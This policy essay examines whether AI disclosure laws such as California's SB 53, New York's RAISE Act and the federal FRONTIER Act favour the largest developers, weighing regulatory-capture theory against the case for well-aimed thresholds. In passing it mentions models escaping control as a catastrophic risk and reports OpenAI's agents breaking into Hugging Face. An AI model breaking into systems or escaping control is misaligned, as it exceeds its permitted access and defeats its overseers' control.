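# Do AI transparency and reporting rules entrench the largest developers?

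## The disclosure rules and the developers they cover

AI disclosure rules require the companies building the most capable AI models to publish or report how they test those models, what has gone wrong with them and how they limit the danger. The European Union and California have such rules in force, New York and Illinois have enacted their own, and a bill before the US Congress would override the state laws with a national one. Critics hold that writing safety documents, filing reports and paying auditors costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, so the rules protect the few companies already ahead, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Defenders answer that legislators wrote the rules so that those companies bear nearly all of the burden. A third group agrees that the leading companies shape the rules to their own advantage, but thinks they do it by weakening them.

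### Capture, entrenchment and the vocabulary of the laws

People in this dispute confuse two complaints about incumbents, the companies already among the leading developers of the most capable models. Regulatory capture is a process in which regulated firms shape a rule or its enforcement to serve themselves at the public's expense. Entrenchment is the effect of a rule that makes incumbents harder to challenge, whether or not they sought it. It is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other, but each can occur alone.

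California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, shows how capture could happen without entrenchment. Late in the bill's passage, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis prepared for the final hearing, legislators made these changes "to address opposition concerns". The opposition consisted largely of business and technology trade associations. If the changes harmed the public, they fit the definition of capture. But they did not entrench anyone, because lighter duties do not make it harder for rivals to catch up with OpenAI, and the higher revenue threshold spared companies smaller than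 OpenAI.

The same law could entrench the largest developers indirectly, without regulatory capture. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes how risk assessments and transparency reports may become normal expectations when startups sell to large customers, raise money or seek a buyer, and reports that some venture capital investors worry about the cost to the companies they fund. If those investors are right, a startup far below every legal threshold would pay for paperwork that its richest rivals already produce, and those rivals would gain even if none of them had lobbied for the law.

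Most of these laws decide whom they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold in California, New York and the federal bill. This measure appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

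According to the text of SB 53 reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A "frontier developer" is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much compute. A startup that makes modest changes to someone else's giant open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) is therefore not a frontier developer.

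A coverage threshold is the level of training compute, revenue or spending above which a duty applies. American drafters combine these thresholds. A company that exceeds the compute threshold is a frontier developer, and if it also exceeds a revenue or spending threshold, it is a "large" frontier developer with more duties.

Developers make most of the required disclosures in two documents. One is the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime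 without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework has to cover the capability levels that would signal such a risk, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using the model inside the company. California sets no standard for any of these, but the law requires a large developer to follow the practices it describes.

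A transparency report accompanies a particular model and describes its capabilities, its intended uses and, for some developers, its risk assessments. Companies often call these reports system cards, and in California a system card that contains the required information satisfies the law.

### The laws side by side

| Law or bill | Status, December 2026 | Who must comply | Main disclosures | To whom | Maximum penalty |
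|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose AI models, whatever their revenue | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Regulators on request; companies building on the model; the public (training summary) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Records of evaluations and risk mitigation; serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Same |
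| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety protocol, annual audit, incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general; the public (redacted versions) | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for later violations |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million annual revenue | Transparency report and incidents; large developers also a safety framework and risk summaries | The public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
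| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | As in California | Much as in California, with incidents within 72 hours | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Risk reporting and an annual independent audit | The public and state authorities | No confirmed figure |
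| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill in the House | Three tiers, all above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report and incidents; higher tiers add a framework, audits and outside verification | The public; Department of Commerce | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

### Europe

The EU AI Act covers smaller developers than the other laws do. It has no revenue test, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold for a general-purpose model at roughly 10²³ training operations, a thousandth of the Californian figure. A provider above that threshold must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, and give usable information to companies that build products on its model. It must also adopt a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free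 and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect the models against theft and tampering, and to report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which is formally voluntary. Most of the information that providers produce under these rules goes only to regulators, whereas California, as Brookings points out, requires companies to publish their safety frameworks.

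These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, dealt mainly with delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. As proposed, it did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the August 2026 enforcement date.

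### The American states

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions that SB 53 left out: a mandatory ability to shut a model down completely, safety measures required before training began, yearly outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties proportional to the developer's spending on compute. For a model with $500 million of training compute, the penalty could have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. SB 53 caps both at $1 million.

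SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires fairly little of frontier developers with revenue below $500 million. They must publish a short transparency report that gives the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk. Large developers must also add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to the report, publish a safety framework, and send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally. The civil penalty applies only to large developers. Brookings estimates that roughly five to eight companies are in that group, including OpenAI,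 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Changing the revenue threshold requires a new law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature yearly recommendations on whether to change the definitions. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers were covered, but legislators removed that power in the same round of amendments that raised the threshold.

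The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, regardless of revenue. It banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and defined large developers as those with revenue above $500 million. As a result, a startup that has spent more than $100 million on compute but has little revenue now falls in the lighter category, though the original bill would have treated it like Google.

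Illinois then brought back the audit that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that it is modeled on the same two state laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit of frontier developers' safety practices by an independent third party, which *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) treats as the law's central feature. The audit bears on entrenchment differently from a framework requirement, because a developer can write a framework with its existing staff but has to pay an outside party for an audit.

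### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The federal bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a wider proposal that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft in mid-2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). They introduced the frontier-model portion as a separate bill on July 23. It has not become law, and its text is still being revised. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In a November 19 release carried by Targeted News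 Service, Trahan summarized an updated version and promised the full text later. The figures below come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It would have to publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The transparency report must include any catastrophic-risk assessments carried out under the company's safety framework, but companies in this tier are not required to have a framework, so some may have no assessments to include.

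A frontier developer becomes "large" when, over the preceding 36 months and counting its affiliates, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It then owes four further things:

- a published safety framework that meets minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary, where California leaves the content to the company;
- a yearly audit, by a third party with no financial interest in the developer, of whether the company follows that framework;
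- reports on catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- a yearly registration that names its principal owners, with a fee to cover the cost of running the register.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a registration, and each day of noncompliance costs it $10,000.

"Very large" developers are those that, over the same 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They have all the duties above and must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. This organization has a harder task than the yearly auditor, who checks only whether a company followed its own framework. It must judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh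 its catastrophic risk. It reports at least every six months, and the developer has 14 days to answer its recommendations in writing. If the organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. That power covers frontier developers in every tier, so even the smallest, which would owe the fewest reports, would be subject to the bill's most severe sanction.

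A company moves up a tier only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that spent $20 billion over three years and earned $40 million would stay in the bottom tier, with no audit and no framework to publish. The Under Secretary may raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. As training gets more expensive, regulators could therefore release companies from the rules, but only Congress could extend the rules to cheaper models. These provisions alone don't establish whether such thresholds keep small developers out of the rules in practice.

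The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill would preempt. States would keep their general consumer-protection law and their rules protecting minors, among other powers. But the bar would cover developers of every size, while the federal duties would begin only at 10²⁶ operations. A developer below that threshold would owe no such disclosures under the federal bill, and no state could require them through its own frontier-safety law.

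## The case that reporting duties protect the largest developers

Matt Perault makes this case in *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in startups and AI companies, so it has a financial interest in how legislators treat startups. Perault argues that many proposed disclosure mandates do little for users and make it harder for startups to compete with larger companies. He expects this to make the AI market more concentrated in the long term, and would accept a mandate only if its public benefits clearly outweighed the burden on startups.

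### How paperwork could favor a large company

Much of the cost of a disclosure does not depend on how many customers a company has. Suppose that documenting a model and having lawyers check the document costs $500,000. A developer with 10,000 paying users spends $50 per user, while a developer with 100 million spends half a cent. The smaller company has to raise its prices or take the money from something else.

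Penalties raise compliance costs further. A company that can be fined for an inaccurate or incomplete disclosure has good reason to pay lawyers to check every line, and Perault notes that some disclosure regimes also carry criminal penalties. A large platform may employ thousands of lawyers and a policy team that can work with regulators to make compliance less burdensome. A startup may not even have a general counsel. It can hire an outside firm, but someone on its small staff still has to manage that firm, and a founder who is unsure what the law requires will tend to buy more advice than necessary.

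The maximum EU fine is never less than €15 million, however small the provider. For a company with turnover of €50 million, that is 30% of a year's sales. The Commission can impose much less, but a cautious lawyer will plan for the maximum. California's civil penalty, by contrast, applies only to large developers.

Perault also objects to rules that differ from state to state. If the pending proposals became law, a startup might have to provide safety data in several states, copyright information in another and warning labels in yet another. This objection applies less to the frontier-safety laws than to AI legislation in general, because New York amended its act to resemble California's. But the two states still set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and Illinois also requires an audit of the largest developers.

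Finally, reporting takes staff time. In a small company, the engineer who knows how the team trained the current model is probably also building the next one, and has to stop to answer a lawyer's questions. Perault argues that large businesses can do this work without taking effort away from their products, but that startups can't.

All of this could happen even if no incumbent wanted the rule. Perault does not name a startup that a disclosure rule has driven out of the market, so the argument is a prediction about how companies will respond to costs.

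### Why an industry might seek regulation

The suspicion that incumbents want such rules draws on *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler proposed that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. He started from the fact that governments, unlike companies, can coerce people. An industry with political influence could ask the government for cash, but new companies would then enter the industry to claim a share. Limits on entry keep the gains among the companies already there. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

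AI disclosure laws differ from airline licensing because nobody needs California's permission to train a model. They are closer to Stigler's further claim that regulation often slows the growth of new firms. His closest example is the weight limit on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state regulated the size and weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect the roads, at a time when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser limits where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, a business that trucks threatened less. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if legislators did care about the roads. The limits seem to have protected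 both the railroads and the roads.

Thomas Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture. Metcalf describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would likely create, and criticizes several proposals for preventing them. The thesis is about a risk, so it doesn't depend on any existing AI law having been captured.

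One reason to expect regulatory capture in AI is that legislators know so little about the technology. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers turn for expertise to the companies they mean to regulate, and that these companies recommend standards resembling their own internal practices. Competitors with fewer resources or a different technical design then struggle to meet those standards. Dickinson does not think this requires bad faith, since companies naturally defend their business models and legislators want to avoid writing an unworkable law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has similarly observed that AI incumbents often write regulation, according to *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, an article on the institute's website.

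One limit of Stigler's theory is that small firms, as he noticed, have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. California's decision to spare smaller developers the heavier duties looks like the same sort of politics. But the R Street Institute, in an essay on AI safety and capture, partly answers this by pointing out that entrepreneurs who have not yet entered a market have no organization to speak for them. They can't lobby for favorable rules as the small refineries could.

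Later scholars have also narrowed Stigler's claim. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, with its most famous line as the main example. Sam Peltzman, another economist in Stigler's tradition, offers a more moderate version, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, because large, established firms handle its costs better. A critic of AI disclosure rules who relies on this version doesn't have to show that the rules are useless or were written to hurt startups.

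### When a costly rule pays for itself

An incumbent may support a reporting duty even though complying costs it money too. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this would make sense. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of competitors, each too small to affect the market price. The dominant firm can raise its competitors' costs, and perhaps its own, by means such as getting the government to impose a product standard. It profits if, at its current output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does. If the price rises by $1 and its average cost by 40 cents, it makes 60 cents more on each unit it already sells. It can then adjust its output and perhaps gain market share as well.

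In the model, the price increase follows from the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit:

rise in price = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + D ÷ (S × (1 − m))]

D measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, S measures how sharply the dominant firm's small rivals change their output when the price changes, and m is the dominant firm's market share. If the dominant firm has half the market and D and S are both 1, the divisor is 3. A rule that adds $3 to rivals' marginal cost then raises the price by $1, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $1. If the firm has 90% of the market, the divisor is 11 and the price rises by only 27 cents. Rivals that supply a tenth of the market have little effect on the price, so the dominant firm gains less from burdening them.

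Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than predatory pricing, where a company sells at a loss until its rivals leave. A company that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first, and it benefits even if the rivals survive. They cite an analysis of an industry-wide wage contract that raised every firm's costs, but most of all those of smaller firms, which relied more on labor. They add that a mandatory standard may cost the dominant firm almost nothing. An AI company that already publishes a safety framework would be in roughly that position if the law began to require one.

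The formula also weakens the argument from fixed costs. A transparency report costs about the same to write whether ten people or ten million use the model, so it leaves marginal cost unchanged and gives the incumbent no immediate increase in price. But Salop and Scheffman allow that a large enough rise in average costs can drive some small firms out of the market and keep others from entering. On this model, paperwork helps the incumbent only if it costs enough to change another firm's decision to compete. That seems unlikely for a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations of training, but more plausible for a small startup whose customers or investors begin to ask for the same documents.

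### Bootleggers and Baptists

A theory that corporate self-interest drives support for disclosure rules has to explain why safety advocates with no financial stake in AI also support them. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained a similar pattern with an example from the American South, where some places banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also made the bootleggers money, without the two groups having to meet.

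The R Street Institute's essay compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and the large developers to the bootleggers. It calls many of the advocates "undoubtedly sincere" but argues that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied for favorable laws directly. Public fear of AI makes it politically easier for a company to support a rule that would otherwise look self-serving. The essay acknowledges that some people in the industry may share the advocates' concerns.

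The essay argues that incumbents would want help from the government mainly because they face competition. It cites research in which the technical lead has moved among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and it reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen roughly 80% since 2023. Companies under such pressure have a motive to burden their rivals. But the same figures show that newcomers were still catching up, and the essay gives no example of an AI disclosure rule that stopped one. It argues for private governance, in which insurers and voluntary standards bodies compete to provide credible assurances about AI systems.

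The theory is a weak way to judge particular companies because it predicts that a self-interested developer will support safety rules in the language of public safety, and a sincere developer would do the same. Telling them apart requires looking at how the rule affects rivals.

### The AI Model Facts proposal

Andreessen Horowitz does not oppose all mandatory disclosure. Perault proposes a short fact sheet, "AI Model Facts", which a developer would publish with each new base model, meaning a model that others can build on. It could contain:

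- the release date and the date at which the model's training data ends;
- the languages the model supports;
- the location of the company's headquarters;
- links to the terms of service;
- scores on well-established benchmarks, if they are uncontroversial and easy to produce.

The developer would correct the sheet after learning that something important in it was wrong or had changed. A startup that fine-tunes another developer's open model would not have to provide a sheet, since it may not know how that developer trained the model.

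The sheet leaves out safety testing, risk assessments and safety frameworks, which would remain voluntary. The proposal doesn't include incident reports either. A customer could learn from the sheet whether a model supports Portuguese, but not whether the developer had tested the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

Perault's reason for the omissions is largely constitutional. American courts are more likely to uphold mandatory commercial disclosures when the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not undue. Perault argues that a developer's predictions about future risks are opinions, and cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California disclosure requirements for online companies. One requirement covered assessments of risks to children, and the other covered reports on content moderation policies.

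Both that objection and the proposal would protect Google as much as a startup. Perault complains that disclosure costs fall hardest on small companies, which is a good argument for exempting them. The fact sheet would instead set the same low requirement for every base-model developer, including those with thousands of lawyers. It would change little for a small frontier developer in California, because SB 53 already requires little of one. The largest developers have heavier duties, so they would see a bigger reduction.

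### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 the argument about motives became a public quarrel. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature". He urged the public to demand information from AI companies, including his own. He told people anxious about misaligned systems, "Force us to publish details on this." He also wanted a transparency regime in place before a crisis.

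On October 14, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, answered Clark's post about it. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". In the terms of Yandle's theory, Sacks was accusing Anthropic of publicly arguing as a Baptist while having a bootlegger's motives.

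The Decoder reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. A week later, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in a longer reply that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. Amodei was still answering the accusation in July 2026, when Quartz (2026) quoted him as saying that shielding AI companies from competition "has never been my goal".

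The point about customers is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could want many startups to build products on its model, Claude, and very few to train competing models. Stigler made a similar point about butter producers, who he said want to suppress margarine and encourage the baking of bread.

The exemption is a better answer, because a rule can't directly raise the costs of a rival it doesn't cover. Amodei overstated the exemption, though, since California still requires transparency and incident reports from smaller frontier developers. The heavier duties fall on Anthropic and on competitors such as Google. Amodei put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $7 billion, and those competitors can afford the duties at least as easily.

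## The case that well-aimed disclosure binds the largest developers

Defenders of narrow disclosure rules argue that legislators can put nearly all the burden on the companies that critics expect the rules to protect. If the duties begin at a high level of revenue or spending, small developers have few or none. The companies above the threshold know things about their models that outsiders can't easily find out. Publishing what they already know costs them less than a licensing system or new legal liability would, and it helps legislators decide whether to regulate further. Such a rule reverses the strategy of raising rivals' costs, because most of the expense falls on the dominant firms.

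### From liability to transparency

Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, came to this approach after Newsom vetoed the first bill. In a 2025 interview with Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, he called SB 1047 a liability law, under which a developer that skipped safety testing could face legal consequences if something went wrong. SB 53 requires a company to disclose whatever safety policy it has. Wiener reads it as allowing a company to say it has no policy, but he expects the public reaction to deter nearly all companies from doing so.

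Wiener also thinks the companies have little reason to complain. Their chief executives had promised Congress, the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would test their models for safety, then objected when he tried to put the promise into law. In the press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2025), Wiener's office presents SB 53 as turning those voluntary commitments into "a level playing field", with no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

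A well-aimed disclosure law requires the most change from large developers that had published little. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) contrasts Anthropic, which already published detailed risk assessments, with Elon Musk's xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing. A duty to publish burdens xAI more than Anthropic, so it may well help one incumbent against another, but it doesn't make either harder for a startup to challenge.

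Tran also reports that some opponents of SB 1047, including Martin Casado, praised SB 53 as more balanced. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that published Perault's case against disclosure mandates. His praise suggests that people who worry about startups can distinguish a broad rule from a narrow one, though it doesn't show what the law costs startups.

### What the companies know

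After the veto, Newsom asked three California academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier AI. According to Wiener, the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions without endorsing any bill. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) later described SB 53 as building on the report's recommendations.

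Bommasani and colleagues' working group starts from cases in which companies knew more about a danger than the public did. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harm. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The group argues that a company with private knowledge of a risk and a product to sell has reason to keep quiet, and that regulators then act late. It does not claim that AI companies have the same motives as the tobacco and oil companies.

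AI companies left a lot unpublished. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

The working group's own report is the best evidence that disclosure informs policy. It relied heavily on company documents to show that risks had grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A month later Anthropic disclosed that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Outside researchers can test a model after release, but they can't see what the company found beforehand.

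But OpenAI and Anthropic published those findings voluntarily, so the example shows the value of disclosure more clearly than the need for a mandate. The argument for a mandate is that companies might publish less as competition intensifies, a concern Anthropic raised when it endorsed SB 53.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that sharing this information is relatively cheap because companies already produce much of it for their own use. An incident report costs nothing until there is an incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly finds that the state laws that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding proposals failed. But this argument holds only for companies that already produce the information, and a startup with no safety team has no existing risk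 assessment to publish. The claim that disclosure is cheap therefore depends on a threshold that exempts such startups.

It is less certain how much legislators can learn from these documents. SB 53 makes it easier to tell whether a company has a plan than whether the plan works. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent", but that managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. Bommasani and colleagues also call transparency insufficient without outside checks, and they note that compliance with mandatory incident reporting in medicine has sometimes been low. California can penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the state may not find out without an audit.

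### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes basing regulation on the company rather than on a model's training compute. Its sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. This means spending on developing or training models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, or better. The figure is only an illustration, and legislators could count spending on compute alone. The paper estimates that five to ten American companies build systems at the frontier.

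The Carnegie test would sort companies differently from California's SB 53. It would cover a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year and had no revenue, while SB 53 would give that laboratory only the lighter duties. It would not cover a developer with $600 million in revenue and $300 million in AI spending, though SB 53 would treat that developer as large if it passed the compute threshold. The Carnegie test could therefore cover a challenger before it had any revenue, but only one rich enough to spend $1 billion in a year.

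Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, along with a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Such models also do better when given more computing time to answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

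Training compute is also hard to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that failed and restarted from an earlier point. If two states decide differently, one may cover a model that the other does not. A developer can arrange its training to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to investigate how it trained the model.

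Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law instead covered any model with dangerous capabilities, companies would have a reason not to look for those capabilities. A law based on spending doesn't give them that reason, because it covers a company whatever its tests find.

They also want the duties themselves to apply to the whole company, since some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulating drugs one at a time makes more sense.

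The same approach would simplify disclosure. SB 53 requires a report when a company releases a new or substantially modified model, so someone has to decide which modifications are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies found in its systems. It would report sooner if it was about to take a step likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially.

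One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already deals with this in other fields, such as banking, where regulators ask whether companies are under common control. They also expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

A spending test deals well with subsidiaries, but companies could still dispute what it covers. A cloud company might call a new data center general infrastructure, and its lawyers could argue about whether a project aims at human-level reasoning. These disputes matter less than disputes over compute if the leading companies spend many times the threshold, because moving some costs to another budget would not bring them below it.

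### Whether disclosure could help challengers

So far the argument is only that a well-designed rule spares small companies. Bommasani and colleagues go further and list competition among the things greater transparency can advance, but they offer no data showing that it has.

Disclosure might help newcomers by sparing them some research. A new laboratory could read the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google and borrow, for free, the capability thresholds, safeguards and incident plans that those companies paid to develop. SB 53 limits what it could learn by letting developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Safety frameworks also don't cover how to train a better model, so the newcomer would save only on safety work, which is probably a small part of the cost of competing with Google.

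Disclosure might also let customers compare developers' safety records. A hospital might then choose a little-known developer whose model had caused fewer problems than a famous competitor's. That comparison would be hard to make under SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that the model cards companies publish vary so widely in detail that they can falsely suggest some models are safer than others, and the law does not set a standard for them. Incident reports are confidential, and the yearly public summaries that begin in 2027 will not identify the developers, so the hospital could compare what companies promise but not how often their models caused problems.

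A common format could also save small companies time. Suppose a startup has ten large customers, each with its own safety questionnaire that takes 20 hours to complete. If all ten would accept one standard document that takes 60 hours, the startup saves 140 hours. If only two customers had sent questionnaires, the document would take 20 hours more than completing them. So if buyers come to expect transparency reports, as Brookings thinks they may, the effect on a startup depends on what its customers asked for before. SB 53 does not create a common format. The federal FRONTIER Act might come closer, since it would set minimum requirements for large developers' frameworks.

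Some startup founders support disclosure. The press release from Wiener's office quotes Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, who expects SB 53 to provide evidence for policy decisions, and Darius Emrani of Scorecard, which runs a platform for people building AI agents. Neither says the law would help a company compete with OpenAI. Businesses that build on or around other developers' models can benefit from knowing more about those models, whether or not anyone new trains a rival.

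The part of SB 53 most plainly meant to help challengers is the consortium it sets up to plan CalCompute, not a disclosure duty. CalCompute would be a public computing cluster giving researchers and startups access to the computing power that a few rich companies now control. The plan is due by January 2027, and Wiener acknowledges that the state still has to find the money.

### Small developers with dangerous models

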